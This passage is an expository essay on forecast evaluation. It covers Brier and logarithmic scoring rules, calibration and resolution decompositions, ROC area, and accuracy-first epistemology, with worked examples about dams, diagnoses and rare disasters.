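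The weights also explain the two ratios in the disaster example. Someone who says 10 percent makes the wrong choice at every threshold between 1 and 10 percent, and someone who says 0.1 percent makes it at every threshold between 0.1 and 1 percent. The first range is ten times as wide. Its mistakes also carry ten times the expected loss on average, because the expected loss from a wrong choice is the distance between the threshold and the right probability, 1 percent. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so its ratio is 100.

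The logarithmic weights are about ten times as heavy in the lower range, which alone would reduce the ratio to 10. The ratio falls further, to 5, because the weights within each range are heaviest at the lowest thresholds. Mistakes at those thresholds produce the largest losses in the range below 1 percent but the smallest in the range above it.

Levinstein uses the theorem to explain why people should use strictly proper rules and how they should choose among them. He suggests that Alice weight each threshold by how likely she is to face a decision there, multiplied by how much would be at stake. If she can't rule out any range of thresholds, her rule will be strictly proper. The Brier score suits someone who expects decisions of equal importance at all thresholds, and the logarithmic score suits someone whose important decisions are mostly at thresholds near 0 or 1. The spherical score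 gives most weight to thresholds near 0.5, which Levinstein considers about right for decisions about rain and picnics.

On this view, choosing a rule partly means choosing which bets matter, and both of the best-known rules may be wrong. Levinstein considers the probability that his house will burn down in the next year. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 would affect how much he pays for insurance, so the logarithmic score fits fairly well. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't affect anything he does, although it carries significant weight in the logarithmic score. A government planning for a disaster that could kill millions might still care about that difference if a cheap precaution were available.

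The logarithmic score also gives as much weight to thresholds near 1 as to those near 0. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* describes a family of rules that can drop this symmetry, with weights of the form t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1). When α and β are both 1, the rule is equivalent to the Brier score. Lowering α alone adds weight near 0, where the thresholds for most decisions about rare disasters lie.

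### Ranking people who forecast rare disasters

On a single yes-or-no question, all strictly proper rules that treat "yes" and "no" alike rank forecasters in the same order, because the forecaster with the higher credence in the right answer always scores better. The rules differ in the size of the gap between forecasters' scores, so they can rank forecasters differently when scores from several questions are combined.

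Suppose Anna and Boris forecast the probability that each of 1,000 dams will fail within a decade. Anna says 0.1 percent for every dam, and Boris says 3 percent. Ten of the dams, or 1 percent, fail.

| | Anna (0.1%) | Boris (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.00998 | 0.01030 |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.0701 | 0.0652 |

Anna has the better Brier score and Boris the better logarithmic score. Which forecast was more useful depends on the decisions people had to make. Suppose an inspection prevents any failure and costs 0.5 percent of the damage a failure would cause. Inspecting all 1,000 dams would cost as much as five failures and prevent ten. Owners would order the inspections if they relied on Boris's forecast, but not if they relied on Anna's. Now suppose the only precaution costs 2 percent of the damage. Boris's forecast would lead the owners to spend the equivalent of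 20 failures to prevent ten, so they would do better to rely on Anna's.

Luck can also change the ranking. Anna would have been ahead on both scores if only eight dams had failed, and Boris would have been ahead on both if 16 had. If every dam had a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of eight or fewer failures would be about one in three. Even with 1,000 forecasts, a narrow lead on either score would be weak evidence about who is the better forecaster.

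Anna and Boris are both miscalibrated, but scoring rules can also rank calibrated forecasters differently. In a case adapted from Levinstein, Bob always learns who is pitching in a baseball game, which puts his credence that the home team will win at either 0.75 or 0.25. Carol has a one-in-five chance of learning the result, and otherwise her credence stays at 0.5. Lower scores are better, so Bob does better on expected Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2), but Carol does better on expected logarithmic score (about 0.55 against 0.56). Carol's occasional certainty is especially valuable for decisions with thresholds near 0 and 1.

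Strictly proper rules agree on some comparisons. If Bob's credence is always 0.6 or 0.4, Carol's is always 0.8 or 0.2, and both are calibrated, Carol has the better expected score under every such rule. Bickel examined five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to four possible answers for each of 15 questions. The Brier and logarithmic rankings on the whole exam had a correlation of 0.991. On one question, though, a tenth of the students would have ranked lower under the Brier score than under the logarithmic score by at least 21 percent of the class. Exams with four plausible answers are weak evidence of how closely the rankings would agree on events with a probability of one in a thousand.

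### The case for the Brier score

Some philosophers think that one rule measures accuracy correctly, whatever decisions people face. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew argued in 2010 that inaccuracy should depend on the straight-line distance between a person's credences and the truth-values. With their other conditions, this leaves only the Brier score. The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection is that they gave no reason to prefer straight-line distance to the sum of the distances between each credence and its truth-value, which would lead to the linear score. The linear score has other faults, but they don't justify using straight-line distance.

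The economist Reinhard Selten offered a different argument in 1998. He thought that if one of two theories is right, the penalty for believing the wrong one should not depend on which is which. The Brier score has this symmetry, so it gives the same penalty for saying 0.1 percent when the right probability is 1 percent as for saying 1 percent when the right probability is 0.1 percent. Under the logarithmic score, the penalties are about 0.014 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. It isn't clear that this counts against the logarithmic score, since underestimating a danger and overestimating it are different mistakes, and the demand for symmetry itself needs to be justified.

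The main objection to the Brier score concerns questions with three or more possible answers. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, discuss the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which counted against the idea that the Earth moves through a stationary ether. They imagine a scientist whose initial credences are 0.04 that there is no ether (the true hypothesis), 0.48 that the Earth drags the ether along, and 0.48 that the ether is stationary. The experiment rules out the stationary ether, and her credences become 0.08, 0.92 and 0. She has eliminated a false hypothesis and doubled her credence in the true one, yet her total Brier score worsens from 1.38 to 1.69.

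This happens because the Brier score also penalizes concentrating credence on one false hypothesis. Dunn answered an earlier version of the objection in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (2019) by proposing to give some propositions extra weight, so that the score reflects how close a false hypothesis is to the truth. Lewis and colleagues show that this repairs some historical cases but not others.

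A logarithmic score that counts only the credence in the true hypothesis avoids the problem, improving from 3.2 to 2.5. But if each of the three hypotheses gets its own logarithmic score and the scores are added, the total worsens from about 4.5 to 5.1. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer the first version of the logarithmic score to the second. It does not apply to a single yes-or-no question, where ruling out the false answer leaves only the true one.

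### The case for the logarithmic score

McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* defends the version of the logarithmic rule that counts only the credence in what happened. In 1966 Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved that this is the only proper rule of that kind when there are more than two possible outcomes, given a technical assumption that McCutcheon removes.

He illustrates why this matters with an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a 1/3 chance of landing six and Beatrice thinks 1/2. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. This argument doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, because the credence in one answer fixes the credence in the other.

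Another of his arguments applies even to yes-or-no questions. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, while another gives 1/3 and 4/5, and both regard the two cities as independent. It rains in both. If we score the cities separately and add the results, the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.484 against 0.5. If we treat the weather in the two cities as one question with four possible answers, the first has the better score, 0.75 against 0.844. Under the logarithmic score, the forecasters rank the same either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

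For the same reason, the difference between two total logarithmic scores measures how strongly the record favors one set of forecasts over another. Each outcome multiplies the support for one forecaster over another, and *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) proves that the logarithmic rule is the only strictly proper rule that fits this way of accumulating evidence. If Anna and Boris regarded the dams as independent, Boris's forecasts made the actual pattern of failures about 127 times as probable as Anna's did.

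Selten mainly objected that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to tiny probabilities. People seldom have good reasons to choose a probability of one in ten billion over one in a hundred thousand, but the difference can decide a ranking. A credence of 0 in something that happens receives an infinite penalty, which makes it an "unforgivable sin". McCutcheon replies that this penalty is fair because someone who gives an event no chance would lose any bet against it, at any odds. Even for a credence of one in a trillion, the penalty is only about 28, or 40 with base-2 logarithms. He adds that if an event's right probability is one in a hundred thousand, even a drastic understatement hardly changes the expected score, because the event is so unlikely to happen.

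The reply about expected scores is less reassuring once the event has happened, because a single surprise can outweigh many good forecasts. The argument from evidence also does not show which forecasts are best to act on. For example, Boris's large advantage in likelihood would not have helped dam owners whose only precaution cost 2 percent of the damage.

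## Discrimination: telling likely cases from unlikely ones

A Brier score does not show why a forecaster did badly. She may have told likely events from unlikely ones but assigned them the wrong probabilities, or she may have been unable to tell them apart. In 1963 Sanders found a way to measure the two faults separately, and Murphy extended it ten years later.

### Splitting the Brier score

Sort the N forecasts into groups as for the calibration score, so that a share r_j of the n_j propositions with credence b_j are true. Each true proposition in group j scores (1 − b_j)² and each false one scores b_j², so the group's average is

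r_j(1 − b_j)² + (1 − r_j)b_j² = (r_j − b_j)² + r_j(1 − r_j)

Both sides multiply out to r_j − 2r_j b_j + b_j². Averaging over all the groups, with larger groups counting for more, gives

Brier score = Σ_j (n_j/N)(r_j − b_j)² + Σ_j (n_j/N) r_j(1 − r_j)

The first sum is the calibration score and the second is the refinement score. Lower scores are better for both. The refinement score measures how mixed the groups are. A group adds nothing to it if its propositions are all true or all false, and adds the most if half are true.

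In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and then labeling each bin with a number. Refinement depends only on the sorting. Someone who says 75 percent on every rainy day and 25 percent on every dry day has a perfect refinement score of 0, but a calibration score of 0.0625 because both labels are off by 25 percentage points.

The refinement score also depends on the questions. If only 1 percent of the events happen, most groups will consist almost entirely of false propositions, however carelessly the forecaster sorts them. Murphy's version separates out this effect. Let r̄ be the base rate, the share of all N propositions that are true. The average of r_j(1 − r_j) is r̄ minus the average of r_j², and the average of (r_j − r̄)² is the average of r_j² minus r̄². Adding the two gives r̄(1 − r̄), so

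refinement = r̄(1 − r̄) − Σ_j (n_j/N)(r_j − r̄)²

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is r̄(1 − r̄), the score of someone who states the base rate every time. Resolution, the sum in the first of these two equations, measures how far the group frequencies lie from the base rate, and higher values are better.

The political forecaster who used credences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 had a calibration score of 0.0075. Of her 100 events, 55 happened, so the uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Subtracting her resolution of 0.0475 gives a refinement score of 0.2, and adding her calibration score gives a Brier score of 0.2075. With the same resolution, perfect calibration would have lowered her Brier score only to 0.2.

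The uncertainty term matters when people compare forecasters who answered different questions. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two diagnosticians. The first has a Brier score of 0.13, and 10 percent of that diagnostician's patients had the disease. The second has a score of 0.23, and 45 percent of the patients had it. Stating the base rate every time would have scored 0.09 for the first set of patients and 0.2475 for the second. The second diagnostician therefore beat this constant forecast and the first did not, even though the first had the lower, and so better, Brier score.

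Even the base rate can be too easy to beat. A forecaster who knows only the season can show resolution over a year by giving rain a higher probability in the wet months. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, recommends a benchmark that already uses such patterns. Siegert scored a set of forecasts of European summer temperatures with a relative of the Brier score. Resolution was 0.079 degrees against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 degrees against a benchmark that also used the previous summer's temperature.

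### Wrong labels and bad sorting

Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can correct a forecaster's probabilities of rain by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she gave the same probability. Foster and Hart prove that, for any sequence of weather, this lowers her Brier score in the long run by at least roughly her calibration score.

A rule that replaces a forecaster's numbers with others cannot improve how she has sorted the days, because days she has put in the same group all get the same new number. The forecast specialists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution.

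Yates considers resolution a more fundamental skill than calibration. He imagines a market analyst who gives a 20 percent chance of a rise before every rise in a stock's price and a 70 percent chance before every fall. The analyst is very poorly calibrated, but an investor could make a fortune by buying after each forecast of 20 percent and selling after each forecast of 70 percent. But the investor would first need to see the analyst's record, and anyone who took the first few forecasts at face value would lose money.

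Real forecasting records also suggest that discrimination is harder than calibration. Yates reports Sanders's finding that poor calibration typically contributed much less to weather forecasters' Brier scores than poor refinement did. Forecasts for four days ahead were worse than those for the next day mainly because the forecasters were less able to tell wet days from dry ones.

### The broken finger

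Dunn describes two processes for judging whether a swollen finger is broken. Process c detects only the swelling and always produces a credence of 0.7. Process d also depends on pain, and produces a credence of 0.5 for little pain and 0.9 for a lot. Doctors use both processes on the same 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a broken finger.

| | Patients | Broken | Credence from c | Credence from d |
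|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little pain | 50 | 25 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A lot of pain | 50 | 45 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Both processes are perfectly calibrated on these patients. The refinement score of c is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the score of d is the average of 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.17.

Dunn agrees that a doctor would rather have d, but he holds that c and d are equally reliable, provided the frequencies are not accidents of this group of patients, and that d has a different merit. To see its value, suppose a treatment makes sense when the probability of a break is above 0.6. A doctor using c would treat all 100 patients, 30 of them unnecessarily. A doctor using d would treat only the 50 in a lot of pain, 5 of them unnecessarily, and would miss 25 breaks. At this threshold, each unnecessary treatment is a loss of 0.6 units and each missed break a loss of 0.4, so the avoidable losses are 18 units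 with c and 13 with d. If the treatment made sense at any probability above 0.4, the doctor would treat everyone either way, and the information about pain would make no difference.

### Ordering calibrated forecasters

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, generalized this comparison. Suppose that A and B are both calibrated. A is at least as refined as B if someone could imitate B using only A's forecasts and a random device. Let v_A(x) be the share of occasions on which A says x, and h(y|x) the probability that the device turns A's forecast x into y. The device must satisfy two conditions for every y:

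Σ_x h(y|x) v_A(x) = v_B(y)

Σ_x h(y|x) x v_A(x) = y v_B(y)

Under the first condition, the imitation uses each number as often as B does. Under the second, it is calibrated.

Process d's forecasts can be converted into process c's by replacing every 0.5 and 0.9 with 0.7. The reverse is impossible because, if a coin toss turned each 0.7 into either 0.5 or 0.9, about 70 percent of the fingers in both groups would still be broken. Process d is therefore more refined. The least refined forecaster always states the base rate, and the most refined states only 0 or 1 and is always right.

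DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, explains that anyone who can consult only one of two calibrated experts should choose the more refined one, whatever decision they face. The more refined expert also has the better expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that all such rules, including the logarithmic one, can be split into a calibration part and a refinement part. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) adds that being better informed, in a sense similar to being more refined, improves the resolution part of any proper score.

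Because this result is so strong, the ordering leaves many pairs of forecasters unranked, including the baseball forecasters Bob and Carol. Bob has the better expected Brier score and Carol has the better expected logarithmic score. If either were more refined than the other, that forecaster would have the better expected score on both rules.

The ordering also does not show how much a second opinion would add. In DeGroot's example, two calibrated experts each give only probabilities of 1/4 or 3/4. In 16 typical cases, both say 3/4 nine times, both say 1/4 once, and they disagree six times. The event happens whenever they agree and never when they disagree, so anyone who hears both can tell whether it will happen, even though either forecast alone leaves considerable doubt.

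### Refinement and Goldman's "power"

In 1986 Goldman distinguished the reliability of a process from its power. Power is the capacity to produce many true beliefs, or to correctly answer a large share of the questions someone wants answered. A process that produces one true belief a year and no false ones is reliable but has little power.

Dunn suggests that the refinement score might measure something like power for credences. A calibrated process with a poor refinement score gives most propositions credences near 0.5, which are usually uninformative. A process can also leave a person uninformed by producing few credences, but the refinement score doesn't capture this.

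Resolution seems a better measure than refinement of what the process contributes. Dunn considers a question with 11 possible answers that seem equally likely until a process assigns a credence of 0.5 to one of them and 0.05 to each of the others. He calls the resulting refinement score of about 0.066 fairly good. But a credence of 1/11 in every answer would already have scored 0.083, so the process improved the score by only 0.017. Most of the good score comes from having so many answers that are probably false.

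### Rare events

The same problem is worse when events are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible disasters happen. Clara gives each of them a 1 percent chance and is perfectly calibrated. David is also perfectly calibrated, but he gives 10 percent to 50 of them, of which 5 happen, and about 0.53 percent to the other 950, of which 5 happen.

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
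| Resolution | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.056 | 0.047 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.73 |

David has found a group of disasters that are 19 times as likely as the rest, yet his Brier score is only about 4 percent better. One reason is that resolution depends on squared differences from the base rate, not ratios. His higher forecast is 9 percentage points above the base rate, a squared difference of 0.0081, but it applies to only a twentieth of the questions. His lower forecast is less than half a point below the base rate and adds almost nothing to resolution.

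Adding up the gains and losses gives the same result. On each of the 5 disasters that David rated at 10 percent, his penalty is 0.81 instead of Clara's 0.98, which lowers his total by 0.85. But the 45 false alarms add about 0.45, and he does no better than Clara on the 5 disasters he missed. The logarithmic score improves by 15 percent.

David's forecasts could be more useful than the small difference in Brier scores suggests. If a precaution prevents a disaster and costs 5 percent of the damage the disaster would do, Clara's forecasts would never justify taking it, but David's would justify taking it 50 times. Those 50 precautions would prevent five disasters and cost as much as the damage from two and a half.

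Luck can also easily reverse a small difference. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that even exactly right probabilities may have an expected score barely better than the base rate's, and can score worse by chance in a small sample. If David's probabilities were exactly right and the disasters were independent, there would be about an 11 percent chance that two or fewer of his 50 would happen, which would give Clara the better Brier score.

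### What ranking measures add

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures discrimination using only the order of the forecasts, not their size. The curve plots the share of real events that trigger an alarm against the share of non-events that do, as the probability threshold for raising the alarm varies. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a study of tuberculosis screening, explains that the AUC estimates the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Clara's forecasts are all tied, so her AUC is 0.5, while David's is noticeably higher at 0.73.

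The AUC depends on how forecasts rank the cases, not on the probabilities themselves. If David had said 90 percent and 80 percent instead of 10 percent and 0.53 percent, his AUC would still be 0.73, but his Brier score would be about 0.64. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) compares several sets of predictions with the same AUC, 0.825, but different Brier and logarithmic scores.

The AUC also does not show how often a tool is right about the cases it flags. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a tool for predicting violence with an AUC of 0.70 might be right about roughly 70 percent of the cases it flags if half of all people are violent, but only about 10 percent if 3 percent are. Some researchers therefore advise against using the AUC for rare events. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) replies that the AUC has a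 clear meaning as a measure of discrimination, but that no AUC value is enough to call a model useful.

A low AUC isn't necessarily the forecaster's fault either. *Risk prediction for individual patients and the pitfalls of selecting an optimal prediction model* (2026) points out that AUC depends heavily on how risks are distributed. For example, if patients' true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, a doctor who states every risk exactly has an expected AUC of only about 0.69. The paper recommends paying more attention to calibration when a patient has to make a decision based on the predicted risk. Yates's preference for resolution makes more sense for someone who can study the record and correct the labels.

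### Whether an expert must discriminate

Foster and Hart think that forecasters show expertise by sorting likely cases from unlikely ones, because only someone who recognizes patterns in the weather can lower the refinement score. If rain usually lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who has noticed this can identify days when rain is very likely to continue or to stop.

Experts don't need to show resolution on every set of questions. A physicist who gives each of 1,000 identical radioactive atoms a 50 percent chance of decaying within its half-life has no resolution, but nobody could do better. Yates similarly objects to calling everyone who states a base rate a "no skill" forecaster, because an experienced banker knows roughly how many personal loans end in default and most people don't. Failing to separate cases that other people can tell apart would count against the physicist or the banker.

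More varied questions may reveal the expertise. The physicist would show excellent resolution on atoms with different half-lives. But a set that is too varied makes discrimination easy, since anybody knows that a sunrise is more likely than a lottery win. Comparing forecasters on the same questions helps, if answering them well takes some knowledge of the subject.

In a mixed set, the wording of the questions alone can raise a forecaster's resolution. Suppose she gives each of 100 leaders a 90 percent chance of staying in office, and 90 do. Her resolution is 0. If the organizers had instead asked whether the leader would lose office for half of the cases, she would have said 10 percent for those. With five departures in each half, her resolution would be 0.16, although she knows nothing more and her Brier score is still 0.09. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions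 for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, discuss this problem for a four-year geopolitical tournament with questions on topics from elections to disease. They propose averaging the results over many ways of matching up the answers to different questions.

A single forecast shows no discrimination. Suppose a forecaster's only recorded credence is 0.10 in an AI catastrophe, and none occurs. Her record has one group containing one proposition, so the frequency and the base rate are both 0. Refinement, resolution and uncertainty are also 0, and would be if she had said 0.001 or 0.49. The refinement score looks perfect only because a group of one can't be mixed. A long record also gets a perfect refinement score if no two forecasts share a number, which is another reason to group nearby forecasts together.

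A danger could get the same 10 percent probability from someone who says 10 percent about every alarming possibility and from someone who has distinguished it from less likely dangers. To tell these two people apart, we would need to know what probabilities they gave on other questions and how those questions turned out.

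## Accuracy-first epistemology

Calibration, discrimination and accuracy are all merits in a forecaster's credences. Accuracy-first epistemologists think that any other merit a credence has must come from its accuracy. They use this claim to derive the rules of rational credence, much as utilitarians derive moral rules from the value of happiness.

### Accuracy as the only basic value

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, borrowed Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. Someone who guesses that a baseball player will get two hits in the next ten at-bats is equally wrong whether the player gets three or ten. But two is a much better estimate if the player gets three hits than if the player gets ten. An estimate of 3.27 hits can also be good, even though no player can get exactly 3.27 hits.

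Joyce thinks beliefs are like guesses and credences are like estimates. A credence estimates a truth-value, which is either 1 or 0, so a credence of 0.7 in rain is never exactly right, but if it rains, 0.7 is closer than 0.5. He concludes that rational people must aim for credences that, in their best judgment, are likely to be at least as accurate overall as any alternative.

In that paper Joyce still called accuracy "only one virtue among many", along with simplicity, informativeness and justification. Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, defends the stronger view that only accuracy makes credences good from a purely epistemic point of view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the arguments need this stronger view. If fitting the evidence also had value of its own, one set of credences could be certain to be more accurate than another and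 still be worse overall.

The main rival to accuracy-first epistemology is evidentialism, the view that a person's credence in a proposition should match how strongly their total evidence supports it. Pettigrew responds by arguing, one principle at a time, that anyone who cares only about accuracy should follow the principles evidentialists accept.

### The dominance argument

The first of these principles is probabilism, which requires credences to be coherent. For example, credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1. Pettigrew's version of Joyce's argument has three premises:

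1. The epistemic value of a person's credences is their accuracy, as measured by the Brier score.
2. Choosing an option is irrational if another option is better however the world turns out.
3. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent credences in the same propositions that are more accurate however the world turns out.

It follows that incoherent credences are irrational. The second premise is a general rule of choice that applies to actions, such as taking an umbrella, as well as to credences. The third is a theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved for the Brier score and Joyce extended to other measures.

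Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p. Exactly one of p and not-p is true, so the total Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the penalty would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The second pair is more accurate whether or not p is true, so it dominates the first.

The penalty can depend on whether p is true. In Joyce's example, a person has credences of 0.6 in p and 0.2 in not-p. The total penalty is 0.20 if p is true and 1.00 if it is false. Changing the credences to 0.7 and 0.3 reduces these penalties to 0.18 and 0.98. In general, if the two credences add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each reduces the penalty by e²/2 in both cases.

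We can see why this works by treating the two credences as the coordinates of a point in a square. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the point to that corner. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between the corners. Moving from any other point in the square to the nearest point on this line reduces the distance to both corners.

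Alan Hájek objected that the theorem would prove little if coherent credences were dominated too. If someone could have any sum of money just by naming it, every choice would be worse than a larger one, but it seems wrong to call every choice irrational. Pettigrew accepts the point and weakens the second premise, so that an option counts as irrational only if some better option is not itself dominated. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) supply the missing proof in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, showing that under any continuous, strictly proper rule, every incoherent set of credences is dominated and no coherent set is.

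The choice of scoring rule still matters. The argument fails under the linear score, under which the incoherent credences scored better in Levinstein's urn example. Even strictly proper rules can rank credences differently. Pettigrew describes Phil, who has a credence of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation. A coherent alternative dominates Phil's credences under the logarithmic score only if it gives the proposition a credence between about 0.849 and 0.859. Under the spherical score, the range is about 0.839 to 0.848. These ranges don't overlap, so if Phil doesn't know which score correctly measures accuracy, no alternative is certain to be better.

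Pettigrew concludes that the argument needs a single correct measure, and argues that this measure is the Brier score. Joyce rejects this restriction. He thinks the argument only has to show that Phil's credences are defective, not which credences Phil should adopt instead. Joyce's reply seems reasonable in this case, since Phil's credences are defective by both scores and the replacements the two scores support are very similar.

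### Updating on new evidence

Coherence restricts a person's credences at one time. Conditionalization is a rule for changing them: after learning E and nothing more, a person's new credence in a proposition should equal their old credence in it conditional on E. Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that a coherent person expects this rule to produce more accurate credences than any other.

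Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.3 that a bill will become law. Tomorrow a committee will either endorse the bill or reject it. Her credences in the four possible combinations are:

| | Becomes law | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee endorses | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Committee rejects | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Her credence that the bill will become law is 0.24/0.40, or 0.6, conditional on an endorsement, and 0.06/0.60, or 0.1, conditional on a rejection. If she plans to adopt these credences, her expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 0.15. If she plans to ignore the committee and stay at 0.3, the score is 0.21. If she plans to overreact by moving to 0.8 after an endorsement and 0 after a rejection, the score is 0.172.

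The proof treats each possible piece of evidence separately. If c(w) is her present credence in a possible outcome w, the part of her expected score that comes from the outcomes in which she learns E is

Σ c(w)S(x, w) = c(E) Σ c(w|E)S(x, w)

where x stands for the credences she plans to adopt after learning E, and both sums cover the outcomes in which E is true. The sum on the right is the expected score of x according to her conditional credences. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, it is lowest when x equals those conditional credences.

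Pettigrew thinks the argument shows that a person should now plan to conditionalize, but not that she must carry out the plan when the evidence arrives. The comparison between plans also depends entirely on her present credences, so if she is badly wrong about how committee votes relate to new laws, the plan she expects to be most accurate could make her less accurate.

### Chance and calibration as rival aims

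Some philosophers think credences should aim at something other than truth-values, and Hájek has proposed objective chance. Suppose a bent coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and it lands tails. On Hájek's view, a credence of 0.7 in heads was a complete success, whereas on the accuracy view a credence of 0 would have been better, even though nobody had any reason to adopt it.

Hájek's view fits the common opinion that someone who said 0.7 made no mistake. But it is hard to apply to propositions that don't seem to have chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives mathematical and ethical claims as examples. Yet some mathematicians surely have better credences about unproved conjectures than others.

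Pettigrew also argues that people can have good reason to respect chances without making them the aim of credence. Suppose someone knows that a candidate's chance of winning is between 70 and 90 percent but has a credence of 0.98 that the candidate will win. A credence's expected Brier score gets worse the further it is from the chance. Since 0.9 is closer than 0.98 to every number from 0.7 to 0.9, it has a better expected score on every chance the person considers possible. Joyce objects that this argument is circular, because the only reason to care about expected scores calculated from the chances is that credences should already follow the chances. Pettigrew considers it a basic principle of choice to reject an option when another has a better expected score on every possible chance, and admits to having no further answer for someone who doubts this.

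Van Fraassen and the philosopher Abner Shimony took calibration as the aim and argued for probabilism by requiring that rational credences could in principle be calibrated. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain fails this test, because it can't rain on 60 percent of similar days and stay dry on 60 percent of them too. Van Fraassen proved that credences can come as close as desired to calibration in some possible course of events if and only if they are coherent.

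Joyce, drawing on earlier work by Teddy Seidenfeld, objects that improving the calibration of a person's credences can move them further from the truth. His example has four propositions, of which the first two are true and the last two are false.

| | True | True | False | False | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second person | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0025 |
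| Third person | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

The second person's credences are all closer to the truth than the first person's, but the second person has a worse calibration score. The third person has strong evidence for the first two propositions and then learns that exactly two of the four are true. The sensible response is to become more doubtful of the last two. But this person can guarantee perfect calibration by ignoring the evidence and lowering the first two credences to 0.5.

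Defenders of calibration can reply that Joyce begs the question by assuming that credences should be close to truth-values rather than to frequencies. This is a fair reply to the comparison between the first two people, but it doesn't explain why the third should ignore good evidence. Van Fraassen has a better answer, because he also wanted forecasts to be informative, and a credence of 0.5 in everything is not. But pursuing both calibration and informativeness requires a way to balance them. The Brier score provides one by adding the calibration and refinement scores, but the total is a measure of accuracy, so using it makes accuracy the aim again.

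The Stanford Encyclopedia also questions the principle that credences are irrational if they have no chance of complete success. By the same principle, someone offered a choice between £99 for certain and a gamble that pays £100 or nothing would have to gamble, because only the gamble could produce the best result.

### Trading one truth for many

If accuracy is the only value, it might seem rational to accept one very inaccurate credence in return for many accurate ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* places such trade-offs first among the objections to theories that judge beliefs by their consequences.

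In a well-known case from Greaves, Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children are indoors and can read her mind. Each will certainly come out if her credence that the first child is there is 0, but the chance falls steadily as her credence rises, reaching 50 percent at a credence of 1. If Emily is certain that the first child is there, her best credence that each of the others will come out is 0.5, for a total Brier penalty of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she is instead certain that the first child isn't there, she can also be certain, correctly, that the other ten will come out, and her total penalty is only 1.

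Switching to the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a credence of 0 in a truth, doesn't remove the problem. Emily's expected penalty would be about 4.9 if she had a credence of 0.01 that the first child is present, compared with 6.9 if she believed what she saw. Yet it seems plainly irrational for her to doubt that the child is there.

A defender of accuracy can reply that credences should fit the facts, not change them, so we should compare Emily's options while holding the facts fixed. Whatever the other ten children do, the first child is there, so a credence of 1 in her presence is more accurate than a credence of 0. The dominance argument also compares credences against fixed facts, so Emily's case does not undermine it.

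This reply seems right about Emily, but it leaves her less accurate overall than if she had deceived herself. The defender can therefore no longer say that people should bring about as much accuracy as they can. The comparison with utilitarianism fails here, because a utilitarian would normally accept a small loss for a larger gain.

### Coherence without expertise

Suppose a man has coherent credences and is certain that the moon is made of cheese. No alternative dominates his credences, because any doubt would make him less accurate if he were right. He expects his credences on this question to be perfectly accurate. He can also conditionalize on everything he learns, but conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so he would dismiss a sample of moon rock as misleading.

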